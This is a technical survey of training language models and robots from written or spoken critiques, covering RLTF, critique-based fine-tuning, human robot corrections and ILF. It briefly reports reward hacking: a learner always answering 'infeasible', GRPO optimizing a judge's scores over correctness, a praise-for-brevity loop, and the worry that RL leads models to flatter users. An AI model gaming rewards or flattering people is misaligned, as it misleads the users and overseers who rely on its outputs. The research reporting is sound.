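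Song and colleagues also considered subtracting each first attempt's reward from its revision's reward. In their analysis, this is usually noisier, and it gives an advantage of zero when both answers are right, even if the revision is cleaner.

The paper proves that the first-attempt baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged if importance weighting is included. The method omits this weighting, so the proof does not cover it as used, and the main support for the baseline is experimental. On logic puzzles and mathematics, the first-attempt baseline led to higher accuracy than the GRPO-style one. It also did better than imitating the correct revisions.

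Like GRPO, RLTF-SD learns nothing from a group in which every first attempt and every revision fails.

### Predicting the critique

The second method, RLTF-FM (for feedback modelling), can learn from such failures because the judge still writes a critique of each one. The learner reads the problem and its own answer, and training raises the probability of every token in the judge's critique. The loss is

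$$\ell_{\text{FM}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_h-\log\pi\big(c_h\mid g(x_h,y_h)\big)\right]$$

where $g$ is a prompt that asks for a critique and $h$ counts the turns of the exchange. The full objective is to maximise

$$J_{\text{MultiTurn}}(\pi)-\lambda\,\ell_{\text{FM}}(\pi)$$

with $\lambda=0.2$ in the experiments. The loss treats the answer as fixed text, so the learner can't reduce it by writing answers whose faults are easy to predict.

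The learner never trains to produce a corrected answer through this loss, so it isn't obvious that the loss should improve its answers. Song and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on the limits of a rare reward. If a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of attempts succeed, estimating the direction of even one component of the gradient takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon_0$ attempts. The untrained learner solved 0.1% of the Binary Matrix puzzles, which implies roughly a thousand attempts. The few successes may also change only a small part of the network's representation of problems and answers. Critiques arrive after every attempt and mention many faults, so predicting them can change parts of the representation that the reward barely affects.

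The proof assumes that the starting model generates all the attempts and that the critiques are varied enough to cover the neglected parts. It shows that the representation changes, but not that this raises the reward.

Song and colleagues also let a model trained this way critique and revise its own answers for up to five rounds on logic puzzles and mathematics. It improved more than models trained to critique themselves through reward alone, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

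### Large gains on puzzles, small gains in mathematics

The learner in the experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the judge was Qwen3-235B, which has about 29 times as many parameters. The judge was given the problem and the learner's answer, and told to write a critique of under 200 words that ended with a verdict. The table shows scores for the learner's first answers after training. These are accuracies from 0 to 1, except on the two writing tests, which are scored from 1 to 10. DAPO and DeepMath are two sets of training problems.

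| Test | Untrained | GRPO on first answers | GRPO on both answers | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500, after DAPO | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500, after DeepMath | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
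| AIME 2024, after DAPO | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| AIME 2024, after DeepMath | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

In Knights and Knaves puzzles, the learner has to work out from people's statements who always tells the truth and who always lies. RLTF more than doubled GRPO's accuracy on these puzzles. With 200 test puzzles, the standard error is about three percentage points, far less than the gap. The same program generated the training and test puzzles, so this result measures learning of one narrow kind of problem.

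The gains in mathematics were much smaller. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, RLTF-FM beat the better GRPO result by 4.1 points after training on one dataset and 5.8 on the other. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, RLTF's largest lead over GRPO was 3 points, or less than one problem. Song and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the larger difference between the training and test problems.

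Language models assigned the writing scores. Training with RLTF-SD raised the learner's LitBench score from 4.20 to 8.80, but the same trained model gained only one point on WritingBench, which covers many kinds of writing and was scored by a different model, GPT-4.1-mini. Much of the improvement was therefore specific to stories or to the way LitBench scores them.

The fairest comparison for compute is GRPO on both answers, since GRPO on first answers alone doesn't need a second answer or a critique from a very large model. Song and colleagues also tested Feedback Descent, which uses feedback to rewrite the prompt without changing the model's weights. It did well on LitBench, scoring 8.25, but scored 0.055 on Knights and Knaves, no better than the untrained model.

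### A model that always answered "infeasible"

Some grids in Shortest Path have no route, and the correct answer for these is "infeasible". When trained with GRPO on first answers, the learner got stuck giving this answer to every grid. Early in training, this increases its reward, because the untrained learner solved only 3.4% of the puzzles and "infeasible" is correct for every grid without a route. The habit is also hard to unlearn, because eight identical answers to the same puzzle give GRPO no training signal. If the trained learner never gave any other answer, its score of 0.385 is the share of test grids without a route.

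A critique can break this habit. In one example from training, the learner moved one square right, decided it could go no further and answered "infeasible". The judge pointed out that the square below was open. On its second attempt, the learner gave a correct route, "right, down, down, down".

### "Correct" or "incorrect"

The content of the critiques mattered, beyond the correct-or-incorrect verdict and the chance to try again. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, RLTF-SD did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves, for first answers as well as revisions.

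With GRPO on both answers, the change made little difference to first answers on Knights and Knaves. That method has no direct way to carry a critique's content over to the first answer, so a better critique does little to improve it.

However, the test removes both the explanation and the judge's superior knowledge of the problem. In the grid example, the judge pointed out an open square and also listed every square on the route. In a mathematics example, the learner had found the right method but made an arithmetic mistake, and the judge wrote out the correct sum, which was the final answer. A learner that revises after such a critique can succeed by copying the answer from it.

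On a Knights and Knaves puzzle, the judge identified a circular assumption and suggested testing cases, without giving the solution. The learner's second answer was correct, but most of the response was general remarks about how to proceed, and the answer appeared at the end without a derivation. The reward depends only on the final answer, so RLTF-SD would reinforce the entire response.

### A larger judge or better use of words?

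The judge is much larger than the learner, so RLTF may mainly transfer the judge's ability. A strong judge isn't enough by itself, because the learner trained with GRPO on both answers also saw the critiques and scored only 0.352 on Knights and Knaves. But the experiments don't compare RLTF with training on the judge's own solutions, or test it with a judge the same size as the learner.

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the written feedback from that of the judge providing it. The researchers trained agents to handle airline and retail customers and to shop in a simulated online store. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every step an agent took and wrote a critique and a corrected action for each wrong one. The researchers then fine-tuned agents on the critiques, the corrected actions or both, while keeping the expert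 and the recorded attempts the same. As in RLTF-FM, the agents learned to write the critiques themselves but didn't have to do so in use.

The experiment covered four agents in two settings. In all eight cases, agents trained on the critiques outperformed agents trained on the corrected actions when both had the mistake in context. The average difference was 5.0 percentage points, though one case was 17.7 points and the other seven averaged 3.1. The same expert wrote both kinds of feedback, so the expert's size can't explain this difference.

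Training agents to copy the expert's complete attempts sometimes made them worse. In the online store, the three smaller agents succeeded 24–43% of the time before training, 15–19% after copying the expert and 59–65% after training on both critiques and corrections. The agents that copied the expert kept searching for products until they ran out of turns. With airline and retail customers, copying worked about as well as critiques for two of the three agents.

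Training on critiques also made later reinforcement learning faster in the one case Zeng and colleagues tried. An agent that started with this training needed about 60 steps of GRPO to match the best result an agent without it reached in 300.

The reviewer does not seem to need to be larger than the agent. When Gemma 4 31B reviewed its own attempts, training on the critiques and corrections raised its success rate by 4.3 points with customers and 7.9 points in the store. But as the reviewer, it could see the reference actions and scoring criteria, which it never saw as the agent. When Zeng and colleagues withheld this information from the expert, the three smaller agents' success rates with customers fell by an average of 7.5 points, though they stayed above their starting levels. The researchers did not repeat the self-review without the hidden information, so Gemma's gains may have depended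 more on knowing the answer than on being able to explain mistakes.

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* compared feedback from GPT-5 mini with the learner's own feedback. At the best settings, the learner's own feedback could improve a new skill as much as the best supervised fine-tuning did, with no loss of earlier skills. The feedback writer could sometimes see a reference answer in this study too.

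Critiques from a weaker model can improve a stronger model's answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model with 3.8 billion parameters critique the answers of one with 14 billion. They reason that a critic can notice a missing condition or an unchecked case without solving the problem. When the larger model revised its answers after these critiques, its accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions.

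Some of the gain on IFEval probably came from the act of revising, regardless of what the critique said. Jin and colleagues collected critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any, and reused them on other answers to the same question. With these critiques and 16 tries per IFEval question, the larger model still produced at least one acceptable answer 88.0% of the time, compared with 77.8% without revising. On the science questions, the misleading critiques eliminated the benefit of revising, and the model scored 83.3%, compared with 83.8% without revising.

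Jin and colleagues then trained larger models on the smaller models' critiques, using the same loss as SDPO. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% at the best checkpoint. On a set of 121 science questions, with a different pair of models, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the last epoch. The researchers kept a critique for training only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. A weak critic could therefore write useful feedback, but selecting that feedback required a way to check the answers.

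Feedback that contains more of the solution isn't always better either. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that critiques of individual steps worked better than a complete reference solution. Their critic was frozen, so it did not become a better teacher during training.

These results suggest that explanations help in their own right, but that much of their value depends on access to the right answer. Nobody has measured how much each contributes in RLTF.

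### Asking for praise in advance

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, September 2025) had already proposed a different way to train on critiques. Its feedback-conditional policy learns what kind of answer tends to receive a given comment, then generates answers that fit a favourable comment, with no revision step.

A judge first comments on many answers. The model then learns to reproduce each answer from a prompt that contains the comment followed by the task. Bad answers do no harm, because the model learns to associate them with bad reviews. In use, the prompt begins with praise, such as a statement that the answer is accurate and clear. Hübotter and colleagues describe this as treating feedback as a goal, whereas their own method treats it as information about the current state of the task.

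The ideal result of this training is

$$\pi_\theta(o\mid x,c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x)\;p_{\text{env}}(c\mid x,o)$$

where $x$ is the task, $o$ is an answer, $c$ is a comment, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and $p_{\text{env}}$ is the probability that the judge would write that comment about that answer. Suppose the original model gives clear, correct answers 10% of the time, correct but rambling ones 30% of the time, and wrong ones 60% of the time. The judge calls these "correct and clear" with probabilities of 90%, 10% and 1%. Multiplying each pair of numbers and rescaling gives 71% clear and correct answers, 24% rambling ones and 5% wrong ones.

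In a second stage, the model writes answers when prompted with praise, and the judge comments on them. Training then pairs each answer with the comment it received, so if the model wrote a poor answer, it learns to associate that answer with criticism rather than praise.

The model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to use the comments. Its accuracy on MATH500 was 68.5% when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when the prompt described an incoherent answer.

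In this study the same judge, the small model GPT-5-nano, supplied comments to the new method and numerical scores to GRPO. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 38.7% for the new method and 38.4% for GRPO, so the comments had no clear advantage over the scores. Later in training, the judge scored GRPO's answers higher than the new method's even though accuracy was similar, which suggests that GRPO was partly optimizing for the judge's scores rather than for correct answers. The result leaves open whether comments have an advantage in RLTF, where the learner uses a critique to repair a particular answer.

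The method also relies on scores more than the paper's title implies. The loss does not include a reward, but Luo and colleagues selected one correct and one incorrect answer per problem for the first stage, and used the judge's numerical scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

Prompting for particular kinds of praise can make training unstable. When the prompts included comments praising brevity, the model wrote shorter answers, the judge gave them favorable feedback for being short, and further training made the answers shorter still. Luo and colleagues stabilized training by removing comments about length.

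They also found that training the same model only to write GPT-5-nano's brief comments on given answers lowered its mathematics score from 27.0% to 9.1%. RLTF-FM also predicts critiques, but its critiques are longer and more specific, and it continues to reward correct answers. Zeng and colleagues likewise mixed critiques with examples of correct actions. Either difference could explain why critique prediction helped in those studies.

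Detailed critiques are expensive to collect from people, so Luo and colleagues also tested vaguer comments. GPT-5-nano wrote one set in the style of a professional reviewer and another in the style of an ordinary user, with remarks such as "I'm not completely sure about the logic". The trained model reached 35.3% with the reviewer-style comments and 32.8% with the user-style comments, both well above its starting score. Comments from real users may be less consistent than those GPT-5-nano wrote.

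## People correcting simulated agents and robots

A person watching a robot can correct it while it is making a mistake, for example when its hand is closing beside a cup instead of around it. Some of the systems below use the correction only to change the current action, and others also store it and train on it.

### Teaching an agent to take advice

Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2021), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, trained simulated agents in three stages:

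1. **Grounding.** The agent practises simple tasks while a scripted coach tells it what to do next. It earns reward for following the advice, and so learns what each piece of advice means.
2. **Improvement.** A coach guides the agent through a new task. The training code records what the agent did and trains a second policy to take the same actions without advice.
3. **Evaluation.** The second policy performs the new task alone.

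The advice-following policy, $q(a\mid s,\tau,c)$, chooses an action $a$ from the situation $s$, the task $\tau$ and the advice $c$. The independent policy $\pi_\theta$ never receives $c$. Training maximises the probability it gives to the coached actions in the recordings $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t,\tau)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,\tau)\right]$$

This resembles self-distillation, with advice as the extra input.

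All the advice was about the next move, and most of it was not language.

| Environment | Advice at every step | Advice given less often |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI gridworld | The next action, such as "turn left" | A target square relative to the agent, or a sentence such as "Open the blue door" |
| Maze with a moving point | An exact direction | A compass direction, or the coordinates of a point on the route |
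| Maze with a four-legged robot | An exact direction | The same as for the moving point |

Less frequent advice means less work for the coach but is harder for the agent to learn. The four-legged robot, for example, made little progress when it had to learn the meaning of route coordinates from reward alone. Watkins and colleagues solved this by guiding the robot with a form of advice it could already follow, then training another policy to take the same actions when given the harder form.

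### The saving in human effort

To compare methods, Watkins and colleagues counted each piece of advice, demonstrated action and reward as one unit of supervision. In the point maze, teaching four new mazes with the best form of advice took about an eighth as many units as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as many as reinforcement learning with frequent rewards. These totals include the units used in the grounding stage, and the savings over four mazes made up for them. With the four-legged robot, that might take many more new tasks.

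BabyAI is the only environment where the advice included sentences. At the same point in training, agents taught with sentences succeeded an average of 33% of the time across seven unfamiliar tasks, compared with 36% for agents taught with target squares. The average success rate was 26% with either step-by-step actions or full demonstrations, and 6% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that a unit is a rough measure of effort. Typing a sentence takes longer than pressing a key, and a program can often compute a reward without any human effort. Agents that needed fewer units also didn't always end up better. In the two smaller mazes for the four-legged robot, agents trained by reinforcement learning became almost perfect after a million units, while the coached agents stopped improving earlier.

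In small trials, researchers at Berkeley each had 30 minutes to coach agents. In BabyAI, the coached agents did slightly worse on average than agents that copied human demonstrations. Coaching was more useful for the four-legged robot, which a person cannot easily control by hand. After 30 minutes of coaching, its agent performed about as well as one trained by reinforcement learning with roughly 3,000 more units of supervision. Each condition had only two or three runs, too few to show how much human time the method saves.

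### Can people use the simulator's channel?

The human trials help show whether a developer could train an agent on messages from a simulator, which cost almost nothing, and have people correct it later through the same input. Watkins and colleagues did this successfully. They used a script to teach the agents what advice meant, and people then coached the agents on harder tasks.

However, the coaches gave advice by clicking on the screen, not by speaking or typing. The software turned each click into the kind of advice the script had used, so the agent never had to interpret an unfamiliar phrase. The trials support the idea for advice in a fixed format, but they do not show whether it holds for ordinary speech.

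People word spoken corrections in many ways, which developers can partly handle by training on many paraphrases, as Xi and colleagues did, or by replacing each remark with the closest sentence from the training data. People are also more likely to give a directive, such as "try the other door", than to state a fact, such as "the door is locked". A simulator that checks whether actions are possible can teach an agent what the factual statement implies, but it can teach directives only with the help of an expert program, like the scripted coach.

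An agent can also appear to understand advice when it doesn't. Watkins and colleagues point out that if "open the door" always arrives when a door is in front of the agent, the agent may learn to open any door it meets, even when a person tells it to leave the door shut. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in RoboThink by pairing the same scene with different corrections. Their robot policy, trained on one model's corrections, could use corrections from other models without retraining, though a fixed template still turned each model's diagnosis into a sentence.

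### Early systems for spoken corrections

Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, combined speech with a joystick. A robot hand can move in three directions and rotate in three ways, but a joystick has only two axes. In their system, the latest remark determines what those two axes do:

$$\hat{a}=B\,z$$

Here $z$ holds the two joystick values, $\hat{a}$ is the six-part movement of the hand, and $B$ is a 6 × 2 table of numbers that a neural network computes from the remark. For example, if a user is sliding a book onto a shelf and it arrives at the wrong angle, the user can say "tilt down a little bit", and pushing the joystick sideways then tilts the hand. For remarks about objects, such as "towards the blue marker", the network also uses the positions of objects. The system used the language model GPT-3 to determine which remarks needed this information.

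Twelve students tried the system on a real robot arm, with tasks such as opening a drawer and watering a plant. They completed significantly more tasks with it than with a joystick whose controls stayed fixed after the first instruction, or with a robot that acted alone after learning from the same demonstrations. The system needed only 50 demonstrations of whole tasks and less than two hours of collecting example corrections.

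Users pressed a button to dismiss each of these corrections once it had served its purpose, and the system did not train on them. It also processed each remark separately, so it could not interpret "undo that". "Rotate" was ambiguous, because some users meant it from their own point of view and others from the robot's. Some participants relied so heavily on corrections that they moved the hand along one axis at a time for most of the task.

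In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used spoken corrections both to change a robot's current action and to train it. Their two-armed robot has a high-level policy that chooses a short command every four seconds, such as "pick up the sponge", and a low-level policy that turns the command into movement. A user who sees a mistake says "stop" and then gives a correction, such as "move to the left". The correction replaces the high-level command, so the robot responds at once. The system also saves the correction with the camera images and later trains the high-level policy to give the same command in similar situations, without changing the low-level policy.

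The table shows the success rates before corrections and the gains in percentage points across the stages of each task. Each test had 20 trials, so one trial accounts for five percentage points.

| Task | Success before corrections, by stage | Gain with live corrections | Gain after training, with no one helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | One item 65%, two items 20%, three items 0% | 25–50 | 20–45 |
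| Making trail mix | One ingredient 55%, two 35%, three 20% | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Cleaning a plate | Picking up plate and sponge 85%, cleaning 60% | 15–25 | 15–25 |

The smaller gains amount to three or four trials and could be partly luck, but success rose at every stage of all three tasks. After training, the robot also began to correct itself. When packing the bag, for example, it generated an instruction to open the gripper wider before trying again to grasp an object.

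The robot often failed even with a person correcting it. Shi, Hu and colleagues attribute this to the low-level policy, which could not always carry out a good command. The policy could follow corrections at all because its training demonstrations included small adjustments. The people who collected these demonstrations pressed a pedal to mark each correction, so the training code could leave out the mistake just before it.

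### Coaching that a robot can do without

Newer robot models can follow a wider range of commands, so people can talk them through tasks they have never practised. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model failed when asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, because the task was too long and unfamiliar. But it could load the air fryer when a person gave it one instruction at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer".

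Ai and colleagues then trained a high-level policy on the coach's instructions, without any new demonstrations of the movements. On five tasks, the robot working alone performed roughly as well as it had with a live coach. The overall plan is the same as in *Yell At Your Robot*, but here the coach mainly teaches the order of the steps and spends less time correcting mistakes.

In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the immediate and lasting effects of coaching separately. The coach was a vision-language model that watched a simulated kitchen robot and named the next step from a list. The robot could usually perform each step by itself but got stuck on longer tasks. Once stuck, it completed the next step within 320 time steps only about 3% of the time. The correct instruction raised this to about 13%. A wrong instruction made the robot less likely to finish the task than no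 new instruction did.

The table shows success on 18 long tasks in kitchens that the robot had not trained in.

| Robot | Coach present in the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 47.4% |
| Original model | Yes | 41.9% |
| Trained on more human demonstrations | No | 49.4% |
| Trained on its own uncoached successes | No | 51.9% |
| Trained on successes coached from camera images | No | 56.8% |
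| Trained on successes coached from simulator data | No | 59.3% |

The live coach made the original robot worse overall, although it helped the robot complete 28.7% of the episodes it had failed alone. Those successes would have raised its success rate by about 15 percentage points, so the robot must have failed with the coach in 21% of all episodes after succeeding in them alone. Some of these reversals would happen by chance, but the coach's interruptions probably caused others. Tao and colleagues avoided much of this harm in training by keeping only the coached attempts that succeeded. They then replaced the coach's instructions in the recordings with the original task, so the robot learned to complete it without coaching.

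A system can also keep a correction without training on it. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a study design in which a participant's remark, such as "grasp the cup from the top", updates a written skill file, and the system generates a new control program from that file. Participants first correct the robot as it stands a cup upright on a table. The task then changes to standing a box upright on a shelf, with or without the saved file, to test whether the earlier corrections reduce failures and effort.

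### What one sentence can fix

Many robot failures are hard to correct in a sentence. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) classified the failures of two robot models on unfamiliar instructions. In about half of the failures, the robot misunderstood the instruction, for example by taking the wrong bowl from a row. In just under a quarter, it picked the wrong object for other reasons, and in 5–7% it abandoned a later step. In the remaining 22–23%, it had the right target and plan but moved too far, too little or with the wrong force.

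The CorrectVLA method deals only with this last group. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the software adds a small adjustment to the robot's commands during that window. The software repeats the adjustment in later attempts without changing the robot's policy.

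Repeating a correction can do harm when the mistake doesn't occur every time. If the robot fails with probability $p$, the correction rescues a fraction $\rho$ of its failures and spoils a fraction $\beta$ of its successes, then the change in its success rate is

$$\Delta=p\rho-(1-p)\beta$$

In 50 simulated attempts to put a mug in a microwave, the robot failed nine times without help. The correction rescued five of these attempts but spoiled 8 of the 41 successes, so

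$$\Delta=\frac{9}{50}\cdot\frac{5}{9}-\frac{41}{50}\cdot\frac{8}{41}=-0.06$$

The robot succeeded three fewer times than it would have without the correction.

A robot can also fail when a user changes its goal partway through a task, for example by saying "the milk, not the butter" after it has reached for the butter. Zhang and colleagues found that a robot given the right task at this point completed it in only 7% of episodes, because in training it had always started from an initial position. Their solution, "undo before redo", opens the gripper and reverses the robot's recent movements before starting the new task. With this step, the robot completed 91–100% of misheard or changed requests in simulation, with no further training. Reversing the arm's movements can't undo some mistakes, such as spilling water, so a person sometimes has to speak before the mistake happens. In a trail-mix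 task, for example, users told the robot to adjust the bag before it poured nuts onto the table.

### Describing an attempt before judging it

Vision-language models could do some of the work of watching a robot, but they tend to treat the robot's attempts as successful. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 to reward a robot for "unfolding the shirt" in a video that showed the robot folding one. The model wrote a program that gave higher rewards for larger changes between frames, so any movement counted as progress.

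D&A, short for Describe and Assess, separates what happened from what was supposed to happen:

1. A model lists the objects in the scene, including those that don't matter to the task.
2. A describer receives the video and the list, but not the task, and writes an account of what the robot did.
3. An assessor receives the task and the written account. It states what success would look like, then gives each moment a progress score from 0 to 1.
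4. When the user wants text feedback, the assessor also explains why the attempt failed and suggests a correction.

The list of objects was essential. One test measured how well the scores ranked good, mediocre and failed attempts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The full method scored 0.626, while asking a model directly scored 0.486. Separating description from assessment without the list scored 0.457, because the descriptions left out objects that mattered.

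The gains in reinforcement learning came from numerical progress scores. Language helped produce the scores, but the robots received no text feedback. In one test, a real robot arm had to put a banana in a bowl but kept picking up a toy ice cream cone, and it succeeded 10% of the time. With D&A's scores as the reward, success rose to 100% in about 90 minutes. With TOPReward, another zero-shot scoring method, it was 5%. Memmel and colleagues also used the scores to train a robot to move a book from a fixed set of good, clumsy and failed recordings. It succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 20% for plain imitation of the good and clumsy recordings.

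Memmel and colleagues tested the written failure analysis separately, in simulation. A language model wrote a control program, saw the result and tried again, with no change to its weights. It succeeded 11.4% of the time without a record of earlier attempts, 40.6% when it could see its previous programs and whether each had worked, and 51.4% when it also received the written analysis. Most of the improvement came from seeing earlier attempts. The progress scores might have provided some of the same benefit as the analysis, since the model without the analysis saw only whether each program had worked. The experiment also doesn't show whether training on the analysis would work better than training on the scores.

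A written description limits what D&A can judge. Memmel and colleagues note that exact positions and distances are hard to put into words, and that the underlying models still sometimes describe things that did not happen. Kwon and colleagues found a similar limit when they had GPT-5 mini, instead of a person, watch failed attempts and write corrections. It had up to ten tries at each failure and fixed none of them. The model is small and the prompt was simple, but judging how far a hand missed, and exactly when, seems to be harder than recognising that it missed.

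### Timing and workload

By the time a person notices a mistake and speaks, the robot is no longer in the situation they are reacting to. Shi, Hu and colleagues therefore also saved the two seconds before each interruption, so that training would include that situation. Speaking an instruction also takes time, so in *Premover*, Park, Jeong and Gong (2026) let a robot start moving before the user had finished. This cut the average time per task from 60.5 to 49.7 seconds without lowering the success rate.

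An AI coach can also be slow. In RoboThink, the robot stood still for about eight seconds during each call to the vision-language model. Successful episodes took a median of 55 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for the policy alone, although the policy alone succeeded much less often when its movements were off target. Pausing is less safe when a robot is pouring than when it is holding a book.

Giving advice after an attempt removes the time pressure, but the advice comes too late to improve that attempt. Watkins and colleagues let an agent attempt a task alone, then a coach marked what it should have done at several points. The advice-following policy turned this advice into individual actions, and the independent policy learned from them. This worked at least as well as live advice in both kinds of maze but worse in BabyAI.

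The amount of work left for people depends heavily on whether a correction lasts. With the joystick system, someone has to help every time. Each of Kwon and colleagues' corrections took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for ten attempts, but every new task or change in the surroundings needed another. For *Yell At Your Robot*, people gave 2,028 spoken corrections over three rounds of bag packing, about 5% of the number of labelled movements in the original training data. That data came from 1,170 recordings of people operating the robot by hand. Spoken corrections made further improvement less work, but only after the much larger effort of collecting the original data.

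Comments can also take less time than other kinds of feedback. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), people taught a robot their preferences either with comments such as "move farther from the stove" or by choosing the better of two attempts. Comments were 11.3% more time-efficient and led to 23.9% higher ratings, partly because people had to watch only one attempt before giving feedback.

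### From simulation to hardware

Much of this evidence comes from simulation, where a program can reset the scene after every mistake and report exactly where everything is. In Tao and colleagues' results, training with a coach that used simulator data raised success by 11.9 points, compared with 9.4 for a coach that had only camera images. A real robot would have to rely on cameras, but it could still keep most of the gain if the model read real images as accurately as simulated ones. Neither *CoachSI* nor the RoboThink results above include a test on a physical robot.

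Kwon and colleagues tested the same method in simulation and on a real robot arm, where it did better. In simulation, the corrections turned 65 of 139 failures into successes on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. On the real arm, whose base they had moved, success at picking up and placing a familiar object rose from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions. With a new object, it rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. Moving the base made the robot miss in a similar way each time, which suits a fixed correction, while the failures in simulation were more varied. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at zero out of 30 on the real arm because the robot lost track of the steps, and a small correction could not fix that.

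## Turning people's written comments into training signals

People commenting on finished answers have more time than a coach talking to a moving robot, but they can still cover only a small fraction of what a model writes during training. Researchers have tried to get more from these comments by using each one to produce a corrected answer for the model to imitate, or by building a reward model from them. A reward model predicts the score a person would give, so it can judge any number of new outputs. Researchers have also brought experts back during training to repair a reward model that has become unreliable.

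### One comment, one corrected example

Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) dates from 2023. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used it to improve summaries of Reddit posts:

1. A language model summarises a post.
2. A person comments on the summary's most important fault.
3. A model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five revisions.
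4. A language model estimates how likely each revision is to have incorporated the comment, and the software keeps the best one.
5. Fine-tuning trains a model to write that revision from the post alone.

The method aims at an ideal distribution of summaries in which better ones are more likely:

$$p^*(x_1\mid c)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta R(x_1,c)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the post, $x_1$ is a summary, $R$ is its quality, and a larger $\beta$ puts more of the probability on the best summaries. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the method samples revisions written using comments and weights them by quality. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, all the weight falls on the best revision $x_1^*$, and training maximises $\log\pi_\theta(x_1^*\mid c)$. The derivation assumes that the sampled revisions were about equally likely, which Scheurer and colleagues justify by the high quality of human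 comments.

The models of the time often failed to follow a comment. When told to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and a version with 6.7 billion did so 8.2% of the time. By 2026, Song and colleagues' learner could make good use of critiques with only 8 billion parameters.

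Comments accounted for only part of the improvement in the summaries. Human judges preferred a revision to the original 59.4% of the time when the model had no comment, 63.9% when it had one, and 69.1% when the software also picked the best of five revisions. Even the selected revisions addressed the comment's main point only 57.4% of the time.

After training on 5,000 revisions, the model's summaries beat human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons. Training on human-written summaries instead gave 28.9%, a difference no larger than its standard error. A reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries did better than either method when it picked the best of 64 summaries from a model with neither kind of training. When it picked from 64 summaries by the model trained on revisions, the figure rose to 50.8%, about level with the human writers.

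### Comments on faulty programs

In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) applied ILF to short Python problems, where researchers can use tests to choose which revisions to keep. One program was supposed to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list, but it added up the three lowest numbers, whether or not they were positive. The annotator explained the error and wrote that the code should ignore zero and negative numbers. The revision added one line to filter them out.

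*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), an expanded version of this work, compares several sources of training data for the same 6.1-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | Programs that passed all tests |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Reference solutions from the dataset | 22% |
| Corrections written by people | 33% |
| Revisions based on people's comments | 36% |
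| Comments and revisions both written by InstructGPT | 19–25% |

The model trained on just 78 revisions. With 100 test problems, the three-point lead over human-written corrections could easily be chance, but the lead over the reference solutions is much larger. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reference solutions were too unlike the model's own code, whereas the revisions kept most of what it had written and fixed its mistakes.

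Unlike the SDPO studies, the experiment included a control that replaced the comments with ones about unrelated programs. Before any extra training, the model repaired a program within ten tries 13.8% of the time with the right comment and 4.0% with an unrelated one. The content of the comments therefore affected the repairs, but nobody trained a final model on repairs based on unrelated comments.

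The low scores for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, are weaker evidence about human comments than they seem, because InstructGPT wrote both the comments and the revisions, while the human comments went to a model trained specifically to make repairs. Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow as models improved.

### Do comments specify intent better than comparisons?

*Imitation learning from Language Feedback*, a blog post by the researchers who developed ILF, argues that comparisons leave a person's reasons unclear. If an agent reaches its goal by running to the right and a person prefers that attempt to another, the agent can't tell whether the person liked reaching the goal or running to the right. A comment can clarify this, making the agent less likely to learn the wrong goal. The researchers also worry that reinforcement learning will maximise a learned reward by any available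 means, such as flattering the user. ILF instead gives the model a specific change to learn.

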